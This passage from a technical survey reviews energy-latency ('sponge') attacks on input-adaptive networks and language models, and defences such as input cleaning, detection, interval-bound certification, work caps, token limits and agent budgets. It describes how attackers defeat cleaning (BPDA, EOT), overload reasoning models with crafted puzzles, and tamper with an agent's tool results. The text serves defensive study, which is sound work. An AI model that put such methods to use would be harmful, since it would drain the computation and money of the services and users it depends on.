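PABEE lost its savings before anyone attacked it, so the choice of test attack can't explain the difference between the two studies. The training data and the exit rule are more likely reasons. Swapping words can change what a sentence means or make it ungrammatical, whereas a small change to pixels doesn't change what a photograph shows. Training on the original label then gives the early layers contradictory examples. The resulting uncertainty also affects a patience rule more, because one disagreement resets the counter, whereas a confidence threshold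 can move by small amounts. The final layer's accuracy on ordinary film reviews was still 92%, so the damage was mainly to agreement among the exits.

Navaneet and colleagues adapted adversarial training to defend vision transformers against their SlowFormer patch. According to the survey by Goyal and colleagues, Navaneet's team kept a small pool of adversarial patches and pasted a random one onto each training image. At intervals, such as every fifth of a pass through the data, they paused training to make a new patch against the current network. In *MOAT*, Goyal and colleagues describe the protection as partial and the training as computationally demanding.

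### Cleaning images

An owner who bought a trained network may be unable to retrain it, but can still process images before the network receives them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *DefQ*, proposed a method for cameras that resembles JPEG compression. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength $F(u,v)$ of each pattern to a multiple of a step size $Q(u,v)$:

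$$\hat F(u,v) = Q(u,v)\cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{F(u,v)}{Q(u,v)}\right)$$

With a step of 40, strengths of 85 and 95 both round to 80, so a perturbation that raises 85 to 95 has no effect after rounding. But one that raises 95 to 105 changes the rounded value from 80 to 120. Rounding therefore removes most small changes and enlarges a few. Qiu and colleagues chose steps between 20 and 60 by comparing clean images with DeepSloth versions of them. The attack had changed the middle frequencies most.

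MOAT defends against attacks on token pruning with three standard operations. It resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, replaces each pixel with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and applies JPEG compression. Goyal and colleagues tested it against DeSparsify on transformers that use ATS. The table shows how both defences performed against attackers who didn't know about them. Higher efficacy means less computation, and operations are given in billions per image.

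| Network and defence | Measure | Ordinary | Attacked | Attacked, then cleaned | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, DefQ | Efficacy | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 84% → 82% |
| ResNet-56, DefQ | Efficacy | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 80% → 77% |
| MobileNet, DefQ | Efficacy | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 78% → 76% |
| Small transformer, MOAT | Operations | 3.12 | 3.98 | 3.26 | 83.5% → 76.5% |
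| Tiny transformer, MOAT | Operations | 0.83 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 79.0% → 67.4% |

Both defences reduce total computation even when only about 5% of images, or fewer, are hostile, because they barely change the amount needed for ordinary ones. Qiu and colleagues argue that DefQ adds no computation, since cameras already compress images this way.

DefQ protects a split deployment less well than its efficacy suggests. If the device holds the first three exits of the VGG-16 network, it classifies 55% of ordinary images itself but none of the attacked ones. After cleaning, it classifies 26% of the attacked images, so the server still receives 74% of them, compared with 45% of ordinary images. For ResNet-56, the device classifies only 7% of attacked images after cleaning.

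MOAT's main drawback is lower accuracy. On the same 500 test images, the tiny transformer without pruning got 78.8% right with 1.23 billion operations per image, while the small transformer with pruning and MOAT got 76.5% right with 3.16 billion. With so few images, the difference in accuracy could be chance, but the small transformer used about 2.6 times as much computation. The tiny transformer also has no gate to attack, so an owner might do better to use it than to prune the larger network.

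A gentler version of MOAT kept 79.1% accuracy and let the attack restore 12.1% of the saved computation, compared with 7.5% for the standard version. Operations rose by 4 to 5% despite the defence. According to the paper's abstract, they stay within 3.4% of normal, but that figure matches the loss in savings, measured in percentage points.

Stronger methods of cleaning the input can use more computation than they save. Goyal and colleagues calculate that one method, which removes perturbations with a diffusion model (a kind of image generator), takes 594 billion operations per image. That is 131 times as many as the small transformer performs when nothing is pruned, and far more than any attack on its pruning could add.

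### Correcting text

Coalson and colleagues noticed that WAFFLE's texts often break grammar. Of the 100 texts that delayed exits most on one task, 84 had a subject and verb that didn't fit together and 31 had a changed name. So they gave ChatGPT 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks and asked it to fix them.

| Task | Ordinary exit layer | Attacked | Attacked, then corrected | Accuracy, attacked → corrected |
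|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | about 6.5 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 54% → 66% |
| Are two questions duplicates? | about 6.3 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 56% → 80% |

ChatGPT's corrections removed about three quarters or more of the added layers. Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker, moved the average exit by at most 0.1 layers, so it's unclear which of ChatGPT's changes mattered. The researchers didn't report how the corrections affect ordinary texts or test them against an attacker who anticipates them.

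The method also takes far more computation than it could save. Coalson and colleagues acknowledge that it takes longer than running the undefended network, and present it as an exploration of why the attack works. They suggest that an owner could run an open model such as Vicuna-13B instead, but that model has 13 billion weights and needs more than a hundred times as much computation per token as the BERT-sized network it would protect.

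### Attackers who anticipate the cleaning

Rounding blocks an attacker who follows gradients, because the rounded value stays the same under most tiny changes. The standard way around this is backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real cleaning step in the forward pass but computes gradients as if it had left the image unchanged. This usually works well enough because a cleaned image has to stay close to the original to be useful. Against random cleaning, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws.

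Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues' GateDrain experiments applied both methods to twelve settings for cleaning images before they reach the gate that sends them to the cloud. The settings covered JPEG compression, fewer bits per colour, random noise, median filtering, random resizing, and a combination of fewer bits and median filtering. When the attacker ignored the cleaning, 85.6% of attacked images still reached the cloud under the best setting, strong JPEG compression. When the attacker accounted for the cleaning, at least 99.8% reached the cloud under every setting.

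On ordinary images, the strongest cleaning settings lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points. Cleaning blurs these images too, which lowers the small model's confidence in its predictions. An owner who used these settings against an informed attacker would pay for more cloud computation and gain practically nothing.

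Cleaning may work less well here than in the DefQ experiments because this gate is so easy to fool. The attack needs only a sixteenth of the change it is allowed, so cleaning can remove most of a perturbation and still leave enough to fool the gate. DeepSloth has to keep the network's prediction uncertain at every exit, so its perturbations can probably lose less before the attack fails.

Qiu and colleagues considered BPDA and expected further ways of hiding gradients to defeat it. Goyal and colleagues argue that MOAT's randomness and rounding make informed attacks difficult and slow. Neither paper tested its claim. The GateDrain results cast serious doubt on both claims but don't settle them, since they concern a different gate and include neither DefQ's own step sizes nor MOAT's full sequence. Randomness does add work for the attacker. GateDrain used eight random draws per step, which makes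 each step take roughly eight times as much computation, but an attacker with a reusable patch does this work only once.

An owner could randomise the gate instead of the image, for example by drawing a new confidence threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 for each input. An image with a confidence of 0.8 would then exit early half the time. This would confuse attackers who learn from single routing decisions, because the same image could give different results. But as with Yellu and Yu's double threshold, an attacker who can perturb the image further can push the confidence past the whole range. Random thresholds also make the probability of an early exit change smoothly with the image rather than switch suddenly, which makes it easier for an attacker to optimise with gradients.

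### Telling attacks from hard inputs

Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose images continue past the early exits unusually often. A simple version would flag every image that continues past the first exit. According to their figures for the MSDNet split between a device and a data centre, this would catch 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images and wrongly flag 5% of ordinary ones. On Tiny ImageNet, it would catch 99.97% but wrongly flag 67%, because most ordinary images there are hard for the first exit.

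If 1% of images are hostile, attacks make up only 16% of the flagged CIFAR-10 images and 1.5% of the flagged Tiny ImageNet images. Blocking flagged images would therefore mostly hurt ordinary users, especially those with hard images.

Judging users by many images works better than judging them by one. If a user's images were independent, the chance that 20 ordinary Tiny ImageNet images would all continue past the first exit would be about 0.03%. But one user's images often resemble each other, and a camera in fog could send hard images all day.

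Attackers can also dilute their traffic. In one GateDrain simulation, they spread their requests over 250 identities, each of which sent only 10% of its images to the cloud. Ordinary users sent 46%, so the attackers looked less suspicious by this measure. However, dilution raised total requests from 50 to 275 per second, which an operator could notice.

Monitoring activation sparsity has the same problem because plain, ordinary photographs also produce few zero activations. Detection should be easier when an attack pushes some quantity far outside its normal range, as QuantAttack does with outliers. Reusable perturbations can also leave traces across many inputs. For example, DeepSloth's universal version raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that the network labeled as birds from 10% to about 17%.

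The survey by Gu and colleagues lists timing, repetition, truncated outputs, confidence and unusual inputs as signals that could reveal an attack when the answers look normal. Timing and confidence also change when an honest user asks a hard question. Repetition is probably more specific, but it would catch only attacks that trap a model in a loop, not those that use well-written puzzles.

### Proving a limit on the cost

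A proof that no small change can open a gate would hold against every attacker within the budget, informed or not. Interval bounds are the simplest way to attempt one. If each pixel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, its value lies in a known interval, and the calculation carries these intervals through the network in place of single numbers. For a sum $y = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$ with each $x_i$ between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the largest possible value is

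$$\bar y = b + \sum_{w_i>0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i l_i$$

and swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the smallest. ReLU replaces any negative end of an interval with zero. If the upper end of a gate's score is still below its threshold when the calculation reaches the gate, no allowed perturbation can open it.

For an early exit with two classes, suppose the score for "positive" lies between 3 and 4 and the score for "negative" between 0 and 1. The network turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so the probability of "positive" is at least

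$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+e^1} \approx 0.88$$

With a threshold of 0.8, the network is certain to stop here. To guarantee this under a patience rule, we would need a proof about the predicted class at each of several consecutive exits.

The bounds for single gates combine into a bound on cost. Let $\bar g_i(x)$ be 0 if the calculation proves that gate $i$ stays closed, and 1 otherwise. Then, for every allowed $\delta$,

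$$C(x+\delta) \;\le\; c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L}\bigl(a_i + \bar g_i(x)\,b_i\bigr)$$

When the calculation can't determine whether a gate will run its block, the next intervals have to cover both cases. In a multi-exit network, the bound is the computation needed to reach the first exit where the network is certain to stop.

Shumailov and colleagues' interval calculation for sponge examples was already a bound of this type. Their attack almost reached it on DenseNet-121 but not on ResNet-18, where we can't tell whether the attack was weak or the bound was loose.

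Bounds are often loose because the interval method doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. One unit computes $x_1 + x_2$, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and another computes $x_1 - x_2$, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. If the gate's score is the first minus the second, the interval method puts it between 0 and 0.8. But the score equals $2x_2$, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, no perturbation could open this gate, but the method can't prove this because its upper bound is 0.8.

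This error tends to grow with each layer, so gates deep in a network are the hardest to certify. Engineers can train a network to keep its intervals narrow, but this usually reduces its accuracy. Gates should be easier to certify if their scores normally stay far from the threshold, as may be the case in the reinforcement-learning SkipNet.

Computing the intervals could show, for example, that for 80% of test images, no change of up to 2/255 can make the network run more than half its layers. This takes about as much work as running the network twice, so an owner would do it before deployment rather than for each request. Most work on certifying neural networks concerns the predicted class, and it's unclear how tight these bounds on computation would be for the early-exit and token-pruning networks in these experiments.

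Such a statement covers only small changes to those test images. An attacker who can submit any image could choose a photograph that is already hard, and then only a bound that covers every possible input still applies. For a skip-only gate, that bound is often just the computation needed to run the full network and its gates.

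## Can hard limits protect the system without giving up the savings?

Even if a network's owner can't stop attackers from fooling a gate, the owner can limit how much computation the fooled gate triggers. Shumailov and colleagues proposed such a limit in the paper that introduced sponge examples. Before deploying a model, the owner measures how much time or energy ordinary inputs use and sets a cut-off above that. If an input reaches the cut-off, the system stops processing it and returns an error.

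On the chip that Shumailov and colleagues simulated, ordinary English–German inputs of 15 characters used 1,572 millijoules on average, with a standard deviation of about 300. A cut-off three standard deviations above the average, about 2,470 millijoules, would limit a sponge example to 1.6 times the ordinary energy instead of 31 times. Longer texts legitimately use more energy, so the owner would need a different cut-off for each length. The owner would also need different cut-offs for each machine, since Shumailov and colleagues found that time and energy sometimes differed by a factor of up to 10 between two similar servers. Counting operations or output tokens avoids this difference between machines but only approximates energy.

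"Sponge Examples: Energy-Latency Attacks on Neural Networks" suggests that cutting off computation at a fixed limit is often enough when the attacker wants to drain a battery. A self-driving car can't safely stop processing its view of the road, so the paper recommends designing it for the worst case, with a fallback such as slowing to a stop while alerting the driver. It also warns that limiting the number of requests doesn't protect a service, because sponge examples increase the work per request.

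### Where to put the limit

A work cap can limit computation without identifying which inputs are hostile. As the survey by Gu and colleagues explains, this is an advantage because detectors make mistakes, and attackers can search for inputs that exploit them, whereas a cap applies the same limit to every input. The cap also cuts off ordinary inputs that need more work than it allows, and the operator controls how many are affected by choosing where to set it.

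A cap limits only the quantity it is set on, however. The survey's example is NMS, the step that removes duplicate boxes in object detectors. Popular detection software has a setting that caps the number of boxes this step returns. Under four attacks, lowering the cap from 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes returned from 152–300 to 6–8. But the software applies the cap after comparing all the candidate boxes, so it protects only the stages that follow. To limit the comparisons, the software would have to discard low-scoring candidates before comparing them.

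TrackShield, a defence for object trackers, puts its limit in the right place by capping the number of objects that enter each matching step. According to the same survey, this cut tracking time under the SlowTrack attack from 139.9 milliseconds to 12.6, and removing suspicious tracks as well cut it to 6.3. But in a second tracker, the limit applied only after another step had analysed the appearance of every detected object, and that step took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds of tracking time under attack.

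In the traffic pipeline that Li and colleagues attacked, the shared buffers limited the work entering the plate reader, but false cars displaced real cars from other images. Li and colleagues suggest a work budget for each path through the pipeline, based on its usual share of the traffic. An operator could also set a budget for each image, so that false cars would displace only real cars in the same image. Even then, an attacker could use up the full budget at every stage, so the operator has to add the budgets together to know how slow the whole system can get.

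### The same service with a cap

We can now add a cap to the service with capacity for an average of 0.5 units per input, where the full network costs 1 unit and ordinary inputs cost 0.4. If the service stops every input at $L$ units and attackers always reach the cap, the hostile share of traffic that uses up the capacity is

$$h = \frac{0.5 - 0.4}{L - 0.4}$$

The last column shows how much more work a crafted request causes than an ordinary one.

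| Cap per input | Hostile share that uses up the capacity | Crafted request compared with an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|
| None (an attacked input costs 1.05) | 15% | 2.6× |
| 0.8 | 25% | 2.0× |
| 0.6 | 50% | 1.5× |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.25× |

A cap of 0.6 therefore more than triples the hostile share the service can handle, without new hardware. The gates still save computation on easy inputs.

The harm from the cap depends on how many ordinary inputs need more than 0.6 units. Suppose 70% of ordinary inputs use 0.25 units, 20% use 0.6 and 10% run the full network at 1.05, for an average of 0.4. The cap affects only the last group, and it lowers the ordinary average to 0.355, so attackers would in fact need 59% of the traffic.

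An early-exit network can give the affected inputs the answer from the last exit they passed. If that answer is right for 60% of them, and the full network would have been right for 80%, overall accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. A network that skips layers or tokens usually has no answer until the end. It could close all its remaining gates, but its training may not have prepared it for that, so refusing the input is safer. The service would then refuse a tenth of its ordinary inputs after using 0.6 units on each, and some users would resend them.

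The survey suggests another design for early-exit networks, which limits how many layers the network runs per unit of time, however confident its exits are. Hard inputs could use the full network while the server had time to spare, and the limit would tighten only when the server was busy. Ordinary users would keep their accuracy most of the time, but attackers could keep the server busy on purpose and reduce accuracy for everyone.

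### Bounded Escalation

Bounded Escalation, the defence Gu and colleagues published with GateDrain, limits how many requests reach the large model in the cloud. When it blocks a request, the user gets the answer the small model has already computed.

Each user has an allowance that holds at most 5 cloud requests and refills at 0.69 per second, one and a half times the ordinary rate. The cloud's queue has 64 places, and users who haven't signed in can join only while fewer than 32 are occupied. Requests from signed-in users go first. An optional global limit admits a combined 14.95 requests per second from users who haven't signed in, with an initial burst of up to 20.

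The global limit exists because attackers can create fake identities. In the simulation, 25 attackers sent 25 cloud requests per second through 250 identities, so each identity stayed far below its allowance. There were also 25 ordinary users, 12 of them signed in. The table gives the 99th-percentile latency of the requests the cloud accepted and the share of signed-out ordinary users' cloud requests that it refused.

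| Defence | Latency, signed-in users | Latency, all ordinary users | Refused, not signed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Allowances only | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Everything except the global limit | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Everything | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

The survey summarises this as a fall in latency from 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds and a rise in refusals from 2.8% to 52.1%, but the two starting figures come from different rows. The refusal rate was 0.8% with no defence.

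The size of the limit almost exactly explains the refusals. The 13 ordinary users who weren't signed in sent about 6 requests per second to the cloud, and the attackers sent 25. The limit admitted 14.95 of these 31 requests, or 48%. It doesn't distinguish ordinary requests from the attackers' requests, so it refused about 52% of the ordinary ones.

The cloud was then only about 56% busy, so the operator could loosen the limit. Raising it to 26 requests per second gave a refusal rate of 17%. Raising it to 32, just above total demand, cut refusals to 3%, but latency for ordinary users rose back to 1.5 seconds. Signed-in users still waited only 76 milliseconds because they had priority. At the original setting, a global limit alone did nearly as well as the full set of rules, with a latency of 94 milliseconds and the same refusal rate. So the global limit stops the flood, and the other rules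 mainly protect signed-in users when the operator loosens it.

Gu and colleagues estimate that the full defence lowers accuracy for ordinary users from 89.7% to 85.5%. Nearly all of this loss falls on users who aren't signed in, whose accuracy would fall by about 8 percentage points. Even without an attack, the defence refuses about 1.2% of cloud requests and raises the 99th-percentile latency of these users from 166 to 260 milliseconds.

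The small model still handles the images it is confident about, so the system keeps its main saving. Bounded Escalation suits a service that can ask its regular users to sign in. A public service with mostly anonymous users would have to choose between long waits and refusing many of them the better model. The simulation also assumes that attackers can't sign in, but they could with stolen accounts.

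### Token limits for reasoning models

Limiting a language model's output also limits its work, because the model performs one step for each token it writes. An output limit doesn't reduce the work of reading a long prompt. Of the controls on reasoning length in the survey by Gu and colleagues, only a hard token limit guarantees a maximum.

The right limit depends on what the application is for. In the ReasoningBomb tests, factual questions took 1,158 tokens on average, competition mathematics problems 11,926 and the most effective attack puzzles 18,759. A service that answers factual questions could set a limit of 3,000 tokens, and an attack could then use at most 2.6 times as many tokens as the average question. The same limit would be far too low for a service for mathematicians, and a limit high enough for most competition problems would let the puzzles use nearly all the tokens they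 use now.

When the model reaches the limit, the operator can still get an answer by inserting the marker that ends the thinking. The model then answers from what it has worked out so far, much like a forced early exit. If the limit instead cuts off the answer itself, the user may pay full price and get nothing useful.

Statistical stopping rules are meant to end a model's reasoning before it reaches the hard limit. *Conformal Thinking*, which the survey describes, presents a rule that stops a model when it is confident enough or when more thinking seems unlikely to help. The rule controls the risk of stopping too early, but only under stated assumptions. Such guarantees usually require new questions to resemble those used to set the rule, and an attacker can choose questions that don't. A stopping rule therefore works best combined with a hard limit, so that the rule can save tokens on ordinary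 questions while the limit caps the tokens used on the rest.

Other methods only make long reasoning less likely. CoT-Valve adjusts a model's weights to shorten its reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, it cut the average from 741 tokens to 225 with less than 0.2% loss of accuracy. In another experiment, instructions to be concise shortened responses by about 48%. Neither method sets a maximum length, and a user who controls the prompt can remove the instruction. Zhang and colleagues note that many proposed remedies aim to improve efficiency, and that not all address security equally.

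### Budgets for agents

An agent uses a language model and tools to carry out a task. It calls the model many times, so a limit on each call doesn't limit the total. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts a trusted program between the agent and everything it calls. This program divides the task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a single token budget. The budget is based on what the most demanding subtasks needed in ordinary runs of similar tasks, or on the subtask's first request if that is larger. The agent doesn't get a new budget if it starts again or changes its plan.

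Before each call, the program reserves the most tokens the call could use. For a prompt of 3,000 tokens and an answer of at most 1,000, it reserves 4,000. If the call uses 3,200, the other 800 go back to the subtask. The agent can't make a call that the remaining budget doesn't cover, so the total never exceeds the global cap. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, it can draw on a shared recovery pool that can't be refilled.

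Chen and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks, mostly customer service, in which an attacker tampered with the output of the agent's tools. The table shows the strongest version of each attack on an agent running Qwen3.8-Flash. Without an attack, the agent used about 179,000 tokens per task and succeeded in 76% of tasks, with or without the defence.

| Attack | Tokens, no defence | Tokens, defended | Success, no defence → defended |
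|---|---|---|---|
| One tool result with 512 KiB of filler | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower with the defence |
| Filler added to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% → 43% |
| Four false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% → 48% |

The defence reduced resource use under the largest attack from 5.1 times the ordinary amount to 1.2 times. It also limits the size of tool results, which the undefended agent did not, so a size limit alone might have achieved much of this reduction. The defence saved only 5% against the false-error attack, because that attack added few tokens.

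The defended agent succeeded in 55 to 64% of attacked tasks with the recovery pool but only 21 to 31% without it, averaged over all strengths of each attack. An attacker who can't run up the bill can still make the agent fail by using up its budget. The trusted program must also independently check that each subtask is finished, for example by looking up an order in a database. Open-ended tasks such as research often have no such record to check.

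### Making the user pay

Shumailov and colleagues point out that providers can charge per query because they know what an average query costs them. A flat price, however, undercharges for expensive queries. With an allowance of 200,000 tokens a day, a subscriber could submit roughly 170 factual questions, 17 competition mathematics problems or 10 of the attack puzzles. The provider doesn't need to know which subscribers are hostile, and subscribers with hard problems can buy more tokens. Charging by which model answers would likewise remove the incentive to trick a router into choosing the stronger one.

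Pricing doesn't help when attackers spend someone else's money, as with an OverThink decoy or a patch in front of a camera. The application's owner can set a daily spending limit, but an attacker who reaches it shuts the application down until the next day. A limit on each request is safer because it leaves money for other requests.

### Meeting a deadline every time

With a hard deadline, the owner has to choose a processor fast enough for the slowest input. If every gate may open, that input could require running the full network plus the gates. The owner then can't use a slower processor, even if easy inputs finish early, but the processor can idle until the next input arrives, so some of the energy saving remains.

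Suppose a camera delivers an image every 50 milliseconds to a processor that draws 10 watts when working and 2 when idle. The full network takes 40 milliseconds to process each image.

| Network and input | Working | Idle | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates, any image | 40 ms | 10 ms | 420 mJ |
| Gates, ordinary image | 16 ms | 34 ms | 228 mJ |
| Gates, attacked image | 42 ms | 8 ms | 436 mJ |

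The gates save 46% of the energy on ordinary images, and the system meets its deadline even if every image is hostile. Under continuous attack, it uses 4% more energy than a network without gates. But the saving depends heavily on idle power. If the processor drew 8 watts when idle, the gates would save only 10%. These figures are assumed, and the published defences don't appear to include such a measurement.

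An early-exit network can also recover some of the hardware saving. If a timer stops any image that reaches 60% of the full network's computation and returns the best answer so far, the owner can meet the same deadline with a processor about 1.75 times slower. But timers can cause problems when images are processed in batches. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, one widely used detection program abandons the remaining images in a batch when time runs out, so one slow image can leave others without results.

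The survey also warns against treating the slowest run in a test as the worst case. A true bound has to cover every input and every state of the hardware. This is difficult to establish on graphics processors because memory caches, changing clock speeds and other programs affect the running time. Testing with all the gates open removes the uncertainty about the input, but the owner still has to allow extra time for variation in the hardware's state.

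### Hiding how long the network took

A network that takes longer on some inputs also leaks information about them. If a classifier has 12 exits, each with its own response time, an observer can learn up to $\log_2 12 \approx 3.6$ bits about each input from the time alone. The survey describes an attack that finds misclassified images using only processing time. It also describes an attack on language models that use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model accepts some of them. The sizes and boundaries of the data packets revealed how many tokens were accepted, and observers could recognise users' queries with over 90% accuracy.

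Constant-time execution removes such differences by making every input take equally long. Running the whole network every time does this but gives up all the savings. Another way is to stop early but hold the answer until the full network would have finished. This saves energy but not time, which matters little in a system that already waits for a fixed deadline. It also hides the response times that black-box attackers used to guide their attacks on early-exit networks and translators. But someone who can measure the device's power use would still see when it stops computing. On a shared server, other users' waiting times could also reveal this.

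An owner can also release answers only at a few fixed times. In the service where ordinary inputs cost 0.25, 0.6 or 1.05 units, releasing answers only at 0.6 and 1.05 limits the timing leak to one bit per input. If time is proportional to work, the average response takes 0.645 units, compared with 0.4 without any delay and 1.05 with a single release time. Delaying answers doesn't reduce the work that a crafted input causes, so the service still needs a cap. With a cap of 0.6, the service can release every answer at 0.6, which is faster on average than using two release times and leaks nothing through timing.
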